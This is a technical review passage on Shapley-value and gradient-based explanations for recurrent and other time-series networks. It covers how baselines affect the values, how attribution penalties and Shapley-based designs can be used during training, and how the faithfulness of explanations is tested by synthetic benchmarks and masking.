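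A bidirectional LSTM reads a sequence both forwards and backwards. One test of explanations for such a network replaces the inputs that an explanation ranks highest with averages and measures how much the network's loss rises. In this test, GroupSegment-SHAP scored higher than five other methods on all four datasets. For recognising human activities, it scored 3.96, compared with 3.45 for the next best method and 2.29 for TimeSHAP. On the transformer data, it was 3.38 times as fast as TimeSHAP on average.

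Grouping the features seems to have helped more than choosing where to divide the time axis. On the transformer data, the score fell from 25.9 to 23.3 when the segments had a fixed length, and to 18.2 when the features were not grouped. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the number of segments mattered more than how they were chosen, and that equal segments usually did as well as elaborate ones. None of the four classifiers it tested was recurrent, but equal segments are a sensible default.

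*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) keeps every cell as a separate player. It starts from a sequence of averages, restores the cells one at a time in random order and records the change in the network's output after each, then repeats this in reverse order. For 14 weather readings over 24 hours, one pass takes 337 runs of the network and gives a marginal contribution for each of the 336 cells. The reverse pass cancels the sampling error from interactions between two cells. In the flag-and-trigger example, the trigger gets all the credit in one direction and the flag gets it all in the other, so one pair of passes gives the exact values.

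The payoff in TempShap is the negative squared error of a forecast, so a positive Shapley value means that a cell made the forecast more accurate. Calculating the error requires the true outcome, so the explanation is available only once that outcome is known.

TempShap is useful when inputs duplicate each other. In one test, an LSTM received two nearly identical copies of a signal. Removing one copy at a time attributed only half of their joint contribution to them, because the LSTM could still use the other copy. TempShap attributed 104% to them. When Zhao and colleagues used whole features as players instead of cells, the figure for the same pair was 347%. The efficiency property fixes the total for all players, but a group's share depends on how the inputs are divided into players.

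They also tested whether TempShap could find two features that affected the outcome only at particular times. It placed them at steps 9.4 and 16.4 on average, close to the true 9 and 17. GroupSegment-SHAP placed them at 13.0 and 11.5 and did not rank them as the two most important features. But the data were independent from one step to the next, so there were no natural segments. Kim and Park's synthetic test contained patterns shaped like the players in their method, and they acknowledge that this may favour it.

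In a further test, Zhao and colleagues deleted cells in order of importance and measured the loss of accuracy. They used LSTMs and two other types of model to compare TempShap with PAX-TS, which measures the effect of small local changes. TempShap's ranking did better in 24 of 27 runs when averages replaced the deleted cells, but in only 3 when the replacements were predicted from the remaining cells. The rankings were the same in both tests, so the choice of replacement values alone reversed the result.

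### The values depend on the baseline

The choice of baseline also affects the Shapley values. In the network that needs both a flag and a trigger, each gets 0.5 when both are off in the baseline. If only the flag is on in the baseline, perhaps because most sequences have one, replacing the flag with its baseline value changes nothing, so the flag gets 0 and the trigger gets 1. If only the trigger is on in the baseline, the flag gets 1 and the trigger gets 0. The network and the sequence are the same in all three cases, and each division satisfies all four axioms.

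The uniqueness theorem selects one division for each payoff function, but a network does not come with a payoff function. Someone has to decide what it means for an input to be "absent", and different decisions give very different results. This is Sundararajan and Najmi's main objection, and they describe the variety of results as "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless" for explaining models.

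An average is a convenient baseline, but it has odd consequences. In the fraud study, a client of exactly average age would get a value of zero for age, however strongly the network relied on it. Averaging can also create an event that no client could produce, halfway between a login and a transaction. A baseline of zero is no more neutral. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the value for a person's gender is 0 if the data record men as 0, and −10 if they record men as 1, although the two models make identical predictions.

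### Replacing inputs independently or conditioning on the rest

Drawing the replacement values from many records avoids relying on a single baseline. The marginal version draws the absent inputs without regard to the present ones, while the conditional version draws values that are likely given the present ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then simplified it by assuming the inputs are independent, which gives the marginal version. If the model is also assumed to be linear, averages can replace the absent inputs. TimeSHAP uses averages, although neighbouring events are rarely independent and a GRU is not linear.

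Conditioning can give credit to an input that the model ignores. In an example by Sundararajan and Najmi, a model squares $y$ and does not use $x$. Nearly every record has $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, but in one rare record both are 5. Knowing that $x$ is 5 therefore reveals that $y$ is 5 and the output is 25. This output is 22.5 above the average, and $x$ and $y$ each get half of the difference.

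Time series make this worse because each reading resembles its neighbours. Suppose blood oxygen stays constant for ten hours in every patient's record, though it differs between patients, and the network uses only the latest value. Marginal Shapley values correctly give all the credit to the latest hour. Conditional Shapley values give each hour a tenth of the credit, because the rest can be inferred from any one of them. A doctor might wrongly conclude that the network remembers ten hours of oxygen readings.

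But the marginal version, like ExpO's independent random changes, can produce sequences that never occur. If it replaces one hour of a steady 88% oxygen saturation with 96%, the jump's effect can persist in the hidden state for hours. Replacing a feature's whole series avoids the jump but can pair very fast breathing with normal oxygen. *ShapeX* (2025) reduces such jumps by filling an absent stretch using the readings at its two ends.

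Conditional values are also hard to estimate. As Chen and colleagues explain, few records match a patient exactly on even one continuous reading, so researchers have to model how the inputs depend on one another. That model can be wrong, and researchers can't check it against the correct conditional values because these are unknown for real data. In the deletion test by Zhao and colleagues, the conditional model filled gaps worse than simple averages did in 22 of 72 cases on one dataset. Even with that dataset excluded, TempShap's ranking beat removing one cell at a time in only 5 of 18 runs, so a poor conditional model does not fully explain the reversal.

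### Replies to the objection

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend Baseline Shapley, a form of Shapley values that uses one explicit baseline and applies the axioms to the model itself, so an input that the model ignores always gets zero credit. They prove that, for a given baseline, this is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and two further conditions: changing an input's units does not change the credit, and if the output never falls as an input rises, a higher value of that input never gets less credit.

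The user must still choose the baseline, and the theorem depends on the axioms chosen. Replacing the second of those conditions with a rule about proportional credit leads to a different method, Integrated Gradients. For a model that cubes the sum of two inputs, with values of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, Baseline Shapley assigns them 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients assigns them 180 and 36.

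Choosing a baseline can be useful because it makes the comparison explicit. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the same age and other fixed characteristics, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant could change. A doctor who wants to know why a patient's predicted probability of ventilation has risen since midnight could use a baseline in which every later reading stays at its midnight value. Readings that had not changed would get a Shapley value of zero. This baseline answers the doctor's question better than the average patient would, although coalitions that mix old and new readings could still be unrealistic.

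Chen and colleagues defend both the marginal and the conditional versions because they serve different purposes. Marginal values show which inputs the model uses in its calculation, which helps with debugging. Conditional values show which inputs carry information about the output, so they can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic through related inputs. Chen and colleagues add that correlated inputs cause similar problems for the coefficients of an ordinary linear model. This is a good reply to the charge that Shapley values are uniquely flawed, but a Shapley value is still incomplete without a stated baseline or method of replacement.

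The choice may also matter less in practice than in these examples. Papadeas and colleagues found that explanations with zero and average baselines usually scored about equally well on two tests of quality. But explanations with similar scores can disagree about which inputs matter, and on one dataset the two tests favoured different baselines. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the average time of a feature's influence moved when they changed the replacement method. Conditioning moved it by about one step or less in eight of nine cases, and by three steps for an LSTM that predicted exchange rates. This is weak evidence that the choice matters little, because most of their profiles were nearly flat, and the average time of a flat profile is near the middle whatever the method.

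It is better to compute a patient's Shapley values with at least two defensible baselines, such as the average patient and the patient's own midnight readings. If low oxygen at hour 12 ranks first with both, the doctor has some reason to trust that ranking. If it ranks first with only one, the explanation should include which baseline was used.

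## Building Shapley values into training

The Shapley values described so far explain a network after it has been trained. Similar values can also guide training. A penalty can limit how much certain inputs affect the output, or the network can be designed to compute the values as it predicts. An attribution is the share of an output that an explanation assigns to one input.

### Penalising the wrong inputs

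The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as an input changes. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise large gradients on inputs that an expert has marked as irrelevant:

$$\sum_n \mathcal L(y_n,\hat y_n) + \lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

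Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $n$, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert has marked input $d$ for that example and 0 otherwise. In the sepsis records, a doctor might mark a field that staff fill in only after deciding to ventilate. With two classes, the penalty shrinks to zero as the predicted probability approaches 0.5, so it is weakest for the patients the network is least certain about.

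In one experiment, images of handwritten digits had a grey square in a corner. Its shade matched the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test data. With the squares marked, it scored about 96%, as well as a network trained on normal digits.

Validation data can't help to choose $\lambda_1$ if they contain the same misleading clue as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the prediction loss are about equal. They used only feedforward networks, and their text data recorded which words appeared but not in what order.

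### Aumann-Shapley values and expected gradients

A gradient describes only how a network's output responds to small changes in an input. Suppose the output rises by 0.05 for each extra breath per minute as a patient's breathing rate goes from 20 to 30, then stays flat. For a patient at 35, the gradient is zero, although fast breathing has raised the output by 0.5.

The Aumann-Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for continuous inputs, avoids this problem. It treats each input as a large number of tiny players. When they join in random order, the coalition always contains about the same fraction of every input, so all the inputs move together from their baseline values to their actual ones. Each input's attribution is its change multiplied by its average gradient along this path. For the patient above, with a baseline of 20, the change is 15 and the average gradient is 0.033, which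 gives the correct attribution of 0.5.

Integrated Gradients applies this rule to neural networks. For the cubed sum discussed earlier, it multiplies the inputs' changes, 5 and 1, by an average gradient of 36, which gives attributions of 180 and 36.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replace the single baseline with random training examples. Their method, expected gradients, calculates

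$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb E_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $x'$ is a random training example and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The attributions add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the average output. Training then minimises the prediction loss plus $\lambda\,\Omega(\phi)$, where $\Omega$ is a penalty on the attributions, called an attribution prior.

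Integrated Gradients typically needs 20 to 300 gradients per example. Erion and colleagues report that one random draw per example is enough for training because the errors average out over many steps. The errors only partly average out when the penalty is on absolute values. For example, two draws with attributions of 0.3 and −0.3 have an average of zero, but their average absolute value is 0.3. Training with one draw therefore also penalises variation between draws.

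Using more draws quickly increases the computation needed. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that training a large image network with 32 draws took about 130 times as much computation as training it with the paper's own method, X-Gradient. But X-Gradient requires a network whose output doubles when its inputs double, so it can't be used with a GRU, whose sigmoid and tanh functions level off.

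### Smoothness and sparsity over time

Erion and colleagues encouraged neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions. For a sequence, the equivalent penalty would be

$$\Omega_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{t}\sum_i\big|\phi_{t+1,i}-\phi_{t,i}\big|$$

where $\phi_{t,i}$ is the attribution of reading $i$ at hour $t$. If one oxygen reading in the middle of a stay has an attribution of 0.5 and the other hours have none, the penalty is 1. Spreading the 0.5 evenly over five hours in the middle reduces it to 0.2. The trade-off is the same as when a witness smooths the outputs.

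The penalty is also lower at the ends of the sequence. An attribution of 0.5 at the last hour adds only 0.5 to the penalty because it has just one neighbour. Since the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average, training can also reduce the penalty by making the predictions more alike.

A sparsity prior concentrates the attributions on a few inputs. Erion and colleagues take each input's average absolute attribution over the dataset and maximise the Gini coefficient of these averages, a measure of inequality that is 0 when they are all equal. Multiplying every attribution by the same number leaves the coefficient unchanged, so this prior does not directly reward making the predictions alike. For hospital records, the prior would make more sense applied to the 35 readings than to the hours, because hour 6 after admission means different things for different patients.

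The published results support both priors, but only on data that are not sequences. On small colour photographs, the smoothness prior lowered accuracy from 93% to 85%, but more than doubled it when the images were very noisy. The sparsity prior was tested on data from 13,000 patients, with one set of measurements per patient. Over 200 repetitions, each using only 100 patients for training, models trained with this prior predicted ten-year survival better than models trained with penalties on weights or gradients.

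In a third experiment, encouraging a model to give related genes similar attributions improved its predictions of how leukaemia cells respond to drugs. The benefit disappeared when the network of gene relationships was random. A smoothness prior over time is likewise most useful when neighbouring hours should matter about equally.

### Attribution penalties on time series

*Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a temporal version. Users mark time steps or frequencies that the model should ignore, and training penalises any Integrated Gradients attribution to them. Marking a frequency is useful when a misleading signal, such as a constant hum, affects every time step.

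They used sensor data from a metal press to predict defective runs. The press's speed affected parts of the signal and, in the training data, was misleadingly linked to defects. Test accuracy was 0.66 without the penalty, compared with 0.95 for a model trained on data without this link. Marking two affected regions raised accuracy to 0.78, but the model then relied on other affected regions. Marking four raised it to 0.82.

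A recurrent network could avoid the penalty in the same way. If a doctor marks a slowly changing reading at hour 6, the network can get almost the same information from hours 5 and 7. Kraus and colleagues did not test recurrent networks, though. Their five models included convolutional networks and a Transformer, and each series contained only one signal.

Penalties on single inputs also can't target a combination such as the flag and the trigger. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) describes CDEP, a penalty that also covers interactions. CDEP uses contextual decomposition, which *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) introduced to explain how LSTMs combine words. This makes it a natural candidate for recurrent networks, although its attributions are not Shapley values.

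### Networks built from small modules

Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, make exact Shapley values cheap by building the network from modules that usually read only two to four inputs each. For a module $f$ with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and baselines $r_1$ and $r_2$, the first input's value is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[f(x_1,r_2)-f(r_1,r_2)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(x_1,x_2)-f(r_1,x_2)\big]$$

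Computing the Shapley values for a small module with two inputs takes four runs of the module. The shallow version of the network sums the modules' outputs to make its prediction, so by the linearity axiom each input's Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values in the modules. With 35 readings there are 595 pairs, which take 2,380 module runs, whereas an unrestricted network would need a run for each of 34 billion coalitions. A person could also plot each module as a surface. But a sum of two-input modules cannot represent the three-test rule from the synthetic task, because that rule requires all three conditions to hold at once.

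The deep version stacks layers of modules, so it can represent more complicated rules. Its attributions are no longer exact Shapley values, though they still add up to the output and an input at its baseline still gets zero. On a dataset of breast-cancer measurements, the average error was 0.017 for the deep version and 0.0001 for the shallow one. KernelSHAP with few samples had an error of 0.037 on the deep network. But on yeast proteins, the deep network's error was 0.050, larger than KernelSHAP's 0.015.

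The deep network predicted about as well as ordinary networks of similar size. On small colour photographs, its accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 80.0% for a similar convolutional network and 99.7% for the best model at the time. The deep network needed about four times as much computation as an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters.

The tests on tabular data provide little evidence about whether small modules can capture complicated interactions. On the yeast data, a model with no interactions had the highest accuracy, 59.7%. The synthetic task included a product of 16 inputs, but each input was between −0.5 and 0.5, so the product was always smaller than 0.00002 in magnitude.

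Because the attributions are available during training, Wang and colleagues could also penalise them. An L1 penalty, on the sum of their absolute values, encourages the network to use fewer inputs. An L-infinity penalty, on the largest absolute value, discourages reliance on any one input. The table shows results for the deep network on the breast-cancer data, which have 30 inputs. Unevenness is the standard deviation of the absolute attributions divided by their average.

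| Penalty | Share of attributions at zero | Unevenness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.209 | 2.04 | 0.960 |
| L1 | 0.841 | undefined | 0.960 |
| L-infinity | 0.429 | 1.28 | 0.957 |

With the L1 penalty, the network used about 5 inputs per prediction instead of 24, with no loss of accuracy. The undefined entry suggests that the attributions were sometimes all zero, in which case the network gave the same output as for the baseline. The L-infinity penalty made the attributions more even but also made a larger share of them zero. On the yeast data, which have only eight inputs, almost no attributions were zero under any penalty.

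These experiments used only tables and images. The design keeps a separate representation for each input, so it would be difficult to adapt to a GRU, which merges all earlier inputs into one hidden state.

### A separate explainer for a fixed network

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, leave the network unchanged and train a second network to estimate its Shapley values. The second network minimises

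$$\mathbb E_{x,S}\Big[\big(v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $v_x(S)$ is the payoff of coalition $S$ for the fixed network. FastSHAP draws the coalitions using KernelSHAP's weights, so this is KernelSHAP's regression with one explainer trained for all inputs. If the estimates do not add up to the full difference in output, FastSHAP divides the gap equally among the inputs.

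On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model runs to match the accuracy that FastSHAP achieved with one run of its explainer. Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on tables and images, but it could also explain a trained GRU without changing the GRU's predictions.

### Predicting with the sum of Shapley values

ViaSHAP combines the explainer and the predictor. Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, train a network to output one value per input, $\phi_i(x)$. Its prediction is their sum, $V(x)=\sum_i\phi_i(x)$, which a further function can turn into a probability. The training loss is

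$$\sum_x\Big(\mathcal L(y,V(x))+\beta\,\mathbb E_S\Big[\big(V(x^S)-V(0)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\big)^2\Big]\Big)$$

where $x^S$ keeps the inputs in $S$ and replaces the rest with baseline values, and $V(0)$ is the output when all inputs are at their baselines. The second term resembles FastSHAP's loss, but $V$ is now the network in training. The network can therefore reduce this term by changing its predictions as well as its explanations.

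Take the network that needs both a flag and a trigger, now with only those two inputs. For an example with both on, training masks one input at a time, with equal probability:

| Input kept | Output | Squared error if the values are 0.7 and 0.3 | Squared error if the values are 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Trigger | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Average | – | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The exact Shapley values, 0.5 and 0.5, give the lowest loss for this network, which is still 0.25 because neither input has an effect on its own. The loss can fall further only if the network gives a positive output when just one input is on.

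The size of this effect depends on β. Suppose β is 10, the paper's default, and the prediction loss is the squared error. Suppose also that the four combinations of flag and trigger are equally common, and that the output is fixed at 0 when both are off. The best network then outputs 0.71 when both are on and 0.29 when only one is. A threshold of 0.5 would still give the right decisions, but the outputs are less clearly separated.

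### What the lemmas guarantee

Alkhatib and colleagues prove three lemmas. First, the values add up to the prediction in any ViaSHAP network, by construction. The other two lemmas apply to a network that minimises the masked-subset loss. An input that never affects the output gets a value of zero, and an input whose marginal contributions are at least as large in one model as in another gets at least as high a value in the first model. Together, the three lemmas imply that such a network's values are exact Shapley values.

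But the proofs assume that the loss reaches zero. This would require each value to equal the change in output when only that input is present, so the inputs could not interact. A different argument extends the conclusion to networks with interactions. If the network is flexible enough and outputs zero at the baseline, it can redistribute the values without changing any prediction, and the exact Shapley values minimise the loss.

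Real training is not guaranteed to reach that point, but a small loss still limits the error. With 15 inputs and a baseline output of zero, the square root of the summed squared errors in an example's values is at most about 2.6 times the square root of its masked-subset loss. A large loss can come from inaccurate values or from real interactions. Running KernelSHAP on a sample of predictions would distinguish these causes.

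Even exact Shapley values leave most of the network unexplained. The last step, adding the values to get the prediction, is easy to follow, but an opaque network calculates each value from all the inputs. That network could even work out the prediction first and then divide it among the features.

### Accuracy of the predictions and explanations

Alkhatib and colleagues tested ViaSHAP on 25 tabular datasets. The best version used a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns its activation functions instead of using fixed ones. It had the best average rank by AUC among seven models, but its advantage over XGBoost and random forests, which both combine many decision trees, was not statistically significant. Versions with ordinary feedforward layers did worse.

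Adding the masked-subset loss to the Kolmogorov-Arnold network did not reduce accuracy overall. AUC rose on 15 datasets, fell on 6 and was unchanged on 4. The change was less than 0.01 on 20 of the 25. The largest gain, from 0.458 to 0.827, was on a dataset where the ordinary network had done worse than chance.

To check the explanations, they ran KernelSHAP on the ViaSHAP networks until its estimates converged. They also trained FastSHAP to explain the same networks. The table gives $R^2$ for some of the datasets. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than giving every input the same value.

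| Dataset | Inputs | ViaSHAP | FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.952 | 0.853 |
| Higgs | 28 | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| Satellite | 36 | 0.873 | 0.126 |
| Indian Pines | 220 | 0.333 | −0.615 |

ViaSHAP was more accurate on 21 of the 25 datasets. To explain 1,000 predictions on Indian Pines, KernelSHAP took about 12 hours and ViaSHAP took about 2 milliseconds. The poor result on Indian Pines suggests that sequences may also be difficult, since a sepsis record has 525 cells.

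The best predictions and the best explanations came from different versions of the network. The version that ranked first for AUC converted the sum into a probability, while the version that produced the explanations in the table did not. On the dataset with the largest gain, the version that produced the explanations had an AUC of only 0.659.

Increasing β made the values more accurate, with little effect on AUC until β exceeded about 200. Accuracy may have improved partly because a higher β discourages interactions, which makes the network easier to explain. Alkhatib and colleagues do not report how much their networks still relied on interactions.

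ViaSHAP also depends heavily on a fixed baseline. Averaging over 128 background records instead lowered AUC on 13 of 14 datasets, and on 11 of the 14 the explanations were less accurate than giving every input the same value.

All of this evidence comes from tables and images. Cheng and colleagues' Shapley-based pretraining, mentioned earlier, is closer to a temporal version, but it uses Transformers. At each hourly prediction, a GRU could output a value for every hour so far. That would make 120 values over 15 predictions, and training would rerun the sequence for each masked subset.

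The effect of the masked-subset loss on interactions would be a greater concern than its computation. A recurrent network often needs memory because an earlier event changes the meaning of a later one, and the loss penalises this kind of dependence. An experiment on the flag-and-trigger task, with a long gap between flag and trigger, could show how large β can be before the network stops using the flag properly.

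## Testing whether the explanations are faithful

Anyone deciding whether to accept an explanation should first write down what it is supposed to show. A mimic tree describes a rule, while a Shapley value describes how much a reading contributed. A doctor may take either to mean that a slightly better oxygen reading would lower the predicted probability, but that is a separate claim. High fidelity or low deviation does not establish any of these three claims. Four further tests can help, though they are generally better at exposing a bad explanation than at confirming a good one.

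### Tasks with a known rule

In the first test, the tester chooses a rule and uses it to label the data. The tester then trains the same type of network on these data, checks that it predicts well, and compares the explanation with the inputs that the rule uses.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built 70 datasets this way, combining ten layouts with seven kinds of background signal. Each example was a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps. In most layouts, they added 1 to a block of cells in positive examples and subtracted 1 in negative ones, so only those cells carried information about the class. They compared ten attribution methods on LSTMs, Transformers and temporal convolutional networks (TCNs), which detect patterns over time without a hidden state, and reported results only for networks with accuracy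 above 95%.

Precision here is the share of the highest attributions that falls on informative cells, and recall is the share of the informative cells' attribution that falls on the top-ranked cells. The table gives both for a TCN, averaged over many cut-offs. DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of Shapley values, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Precision, fixed block | Recall, fixed block | Precision, moving block | Recall, moving block |
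|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.247 | 0.395 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

These scores are hard to judge without a random ranking for comparison. The standard blocks covered more than 35% of the cells, so a random ranking would have a precision of at least about 0.35 at any one cut-off.

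The attribution methods identified important time steps better than important features. If a step contained any informative cells, nearly all of its features received high attributions. On a sepsis record, a method would correctly pick out hour 6 but highlight nearly all 35 of its readings. The type of network mattered more than the attribution method. For LSTMs, masking the top-ranked cells had about the same effect as masking random ones.

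The rescaling in the last row scores time and features separately. It masks each whole time step and measures how much the attributions change, then does the same for each feature in the important steps, and multiplies the two results. If a tenth of the steps are important, this takes about 300 attribution calculations per example instead of one.

A faithful explanation can get a low score, because the network may not need every informative cell. With independent noise of the size used in the benchmark, the average of nine informative cells gives the right class 99.9% of the time. A faithful explanation of a network that used only those nine would have about 1% recall. One of the synthetic datasets in *AnchorMoE*, a 2026 paper on time-series classification, has a similar problem. It contains a short pattern that defines the class and a weak offset that also depends on the class, but only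 the pattern counts as correct. If a network used the offset, a faithful explanation would include it and score lower.

The flag-and-trigger task avoids this problem because no network can solve it without both inputs. The synthetic data should have the same length and number of features as the real data. It should not be tailored to the method under test, as it was when Zheng and colleagues built theirs from the same parts as their forecaster: a level, a spread and a repeating cycle for each signal. If a method's precision is not clearly above that of a random ranking over several training runs, there is little reason to trust it on hospital records.

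### Why early steps disappear

Gradient explanations have a particular problem with recurrent networks. The gradient for an input at step $t$ has to pass back through every later hidden state:

$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial h_T}\Big(\prod_{i=t+1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}\Big)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) shows that the fraction of the gradient kept at each step of an LSTM depends mainly on the forget gate, which controls how much of the cell state to keep. If each step keeps 90% of the gradient, only 0.5% remains after 50 steps. The paper calls this vanishing saliency. A gate of 0.99 would keep about 60% over the same 50 steps, so the effect is not inevitable. A small gradient can also be accurate if the network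 no longer retains information from the early steps.

The experiments help separate these cases. Each example had 100 features over 100 steps, with the informative block early, in the middle or late. The table gives each network's accuracy, followed by the overlap between its gradients and the data. Because of the background noise, even a perfect explanation would have an overlap well below 1.

| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
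|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4% / 0.000 | 98.6% / 0.000 | 100% / 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7% / 0.000 | 53.2% / 0.000 | 100% / 0.013 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100% / 0.103 | 100% / 0.124 | 100% / 0.110 |

The middle block shows that the LSTM's explanation was wrong. The LSTM was right 98.6% of the time there, so it must have used the informative cells, yet its gradients did not identify them. The early block does not show that the explanation was wrong, because the network had learned almost nothing in that case.

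At each step, input-cell attention gives the LSTM a weighted mixture of all inputs so far, instead of only the current one. This creates a short path from the final prediction back to every earlier input. Because this method changes the network, it can't repair the explanations of a model that a hospital already uses.

Ismail and colleagues found further evidence in brain scans. They trained networks to identify the task a person was performing from recordings that ended with an uninformative rest period. More than 70% of the inputs ranked highest by the LSTM's gradients came from that period, and removing the top 10% lowered its accuracy by only 2%. Removing the inputs chosen using the network with input-cell attention lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The ordinary LSTM was therefore using inputs that its gradients had not ranked highly.

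### Saliency-guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, keep the network's design and change how it is trained. For each example, training replaces the $k$ inputs with the lowest gradients by random values, giving a masked copy $\tilde x$. It then minimises

$$\mathcal L(f(x),y)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

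where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between the predicted probabilities for the two versions. The network therefore learns to ignore inputs with small gradients. On a set of small photographs, this made training about 3.3 times as long.

Each network's precision was compared with that of a random ranking across the benchmark's ten layouts. A negative number means the explanation did worse than random.

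| Network | Gradient: ordinary → guided | Integrated Gradients: ordinary → guided |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 → −0.119 | −0.083 → −0.024 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 → 0.118 | 0.188 → 0.245 |
| TCN | 0.106 → 0.168 | 0.233 → 0.291 |
| Transformer | −0.054 → −0.062 | 0.061 → 0.044 |

For the ordinary LSTM, all six attribution methods stayed below random even after guided training. In a simpler experiment, guided training removed the LSTM's bias towards late steps. Guided training may therefore help to find the right part of a sequence, but these results do not support using it to find the right readings in an ordinary LSTM.

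### Masking inputs and watching the output

Masking tests can use the real network and real records. The tester replaces the top-ranked inputs with baseline values, measures how much the output changes, and does the same for randomly chosen and bottom-ranked inputs. If the ranking is faithful, masking the top-ranked inputs should usually change the output most.

Masking one input at a time can make inputs that matter look irrelevant. Suppose a network outputs 1 when at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is on. If both are on, masking either one leaves the output unchanged. The table compares this network with one that needs both inputs.

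| Network | Remove one input | Remove both | Restore one after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs either input | No change | Falls by 1 | Rises by 1 |
| Needs both inputs | Falls by 1 | Falls by 1 | No change |

Testers should remove inputs in groups as well as one at a time, and should also start from a fully masked sequence and add inputs back. This matters for hospital records because neighbouring readings often duplicate each other. If oxygen has been low for ten hours, removing one hour's reading may not change the model's prediction.

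But opposite effects can cancel when testers remove inputs together, just as they can when TimeSHAP merges old events. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, instead remove inputs one at a time and add up the size of every change:

$$\text{CPD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert f(x^{(k)})-f(x^{(k+1)})\big\rVert_1$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the sequence after removing the $k$ top-ranked cells. For networks that predict death in intensive care, the table compares this score with the share of predictions that stay the same after masking 10% of the cells. The Extrmask method learns which cells to mask.

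| Explanation method | Predictions unchanged (lower is better) | CPD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by size | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| Integrated Gradients, ranked with sign | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

The second and third rows use the same attributions. Ranking them with their signs groups inputs that push in the same direction, which gives the best result on the first score but a worse one on the second. CPD can also mislead, because alternating between positive and negative inputs inflates it, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge.

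### Unrealistic sequences

Masked sequences may differ from anything the network saw in training, so the output can change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because important information is missing. The replacement value may also push the network towards one of the classes. If zeros make it predict "no ventilation", masking with zeros can't overturn that prediction, however good the ranking is.

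Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found that the measured faithfulness of explanations differed between classes on four real datasets. They measured how much faster a prediction deteriorated when they masked the most important time steps first instead of the least important. Plain gradients often scored near or below zero, no better than a random order. Because an average score can hide a complete failure on one class, they subtract a penalty for the difference between the classes' scores. If two classes score 1 and 0, the penalty lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.

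In a follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) checked masking scores against known answers on eight synthetic datasets. Attributions located the informative steps better for one class in seven datasets, while masking scores favoured the other class in six. For individual examples, the average correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Neither study used recurrent networks, and the measures may disagree partly because a network can use just the edge of a pattern when the known answer covers all of it. Even so, a good masking score is weak evidence that an explanation has found the true pattern.

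Retraining the network on masked data makes the masked sequences familiar, but the retrained network can switch to inputs that duplicate the masked ones, and the pattern of missing values may itself reveal the class. When Ismail and colleagues removed important pixels from handwritten digits, neither retraining nor masking with the average pixel value gave the same result as replacing the pixels with the digits' natural black background. *AnchorMoE* retrains a separate classifier on the 20% of steps that an explanation ranks highest. This shows whether those steps help to predict the label, but not whether the original network used them.

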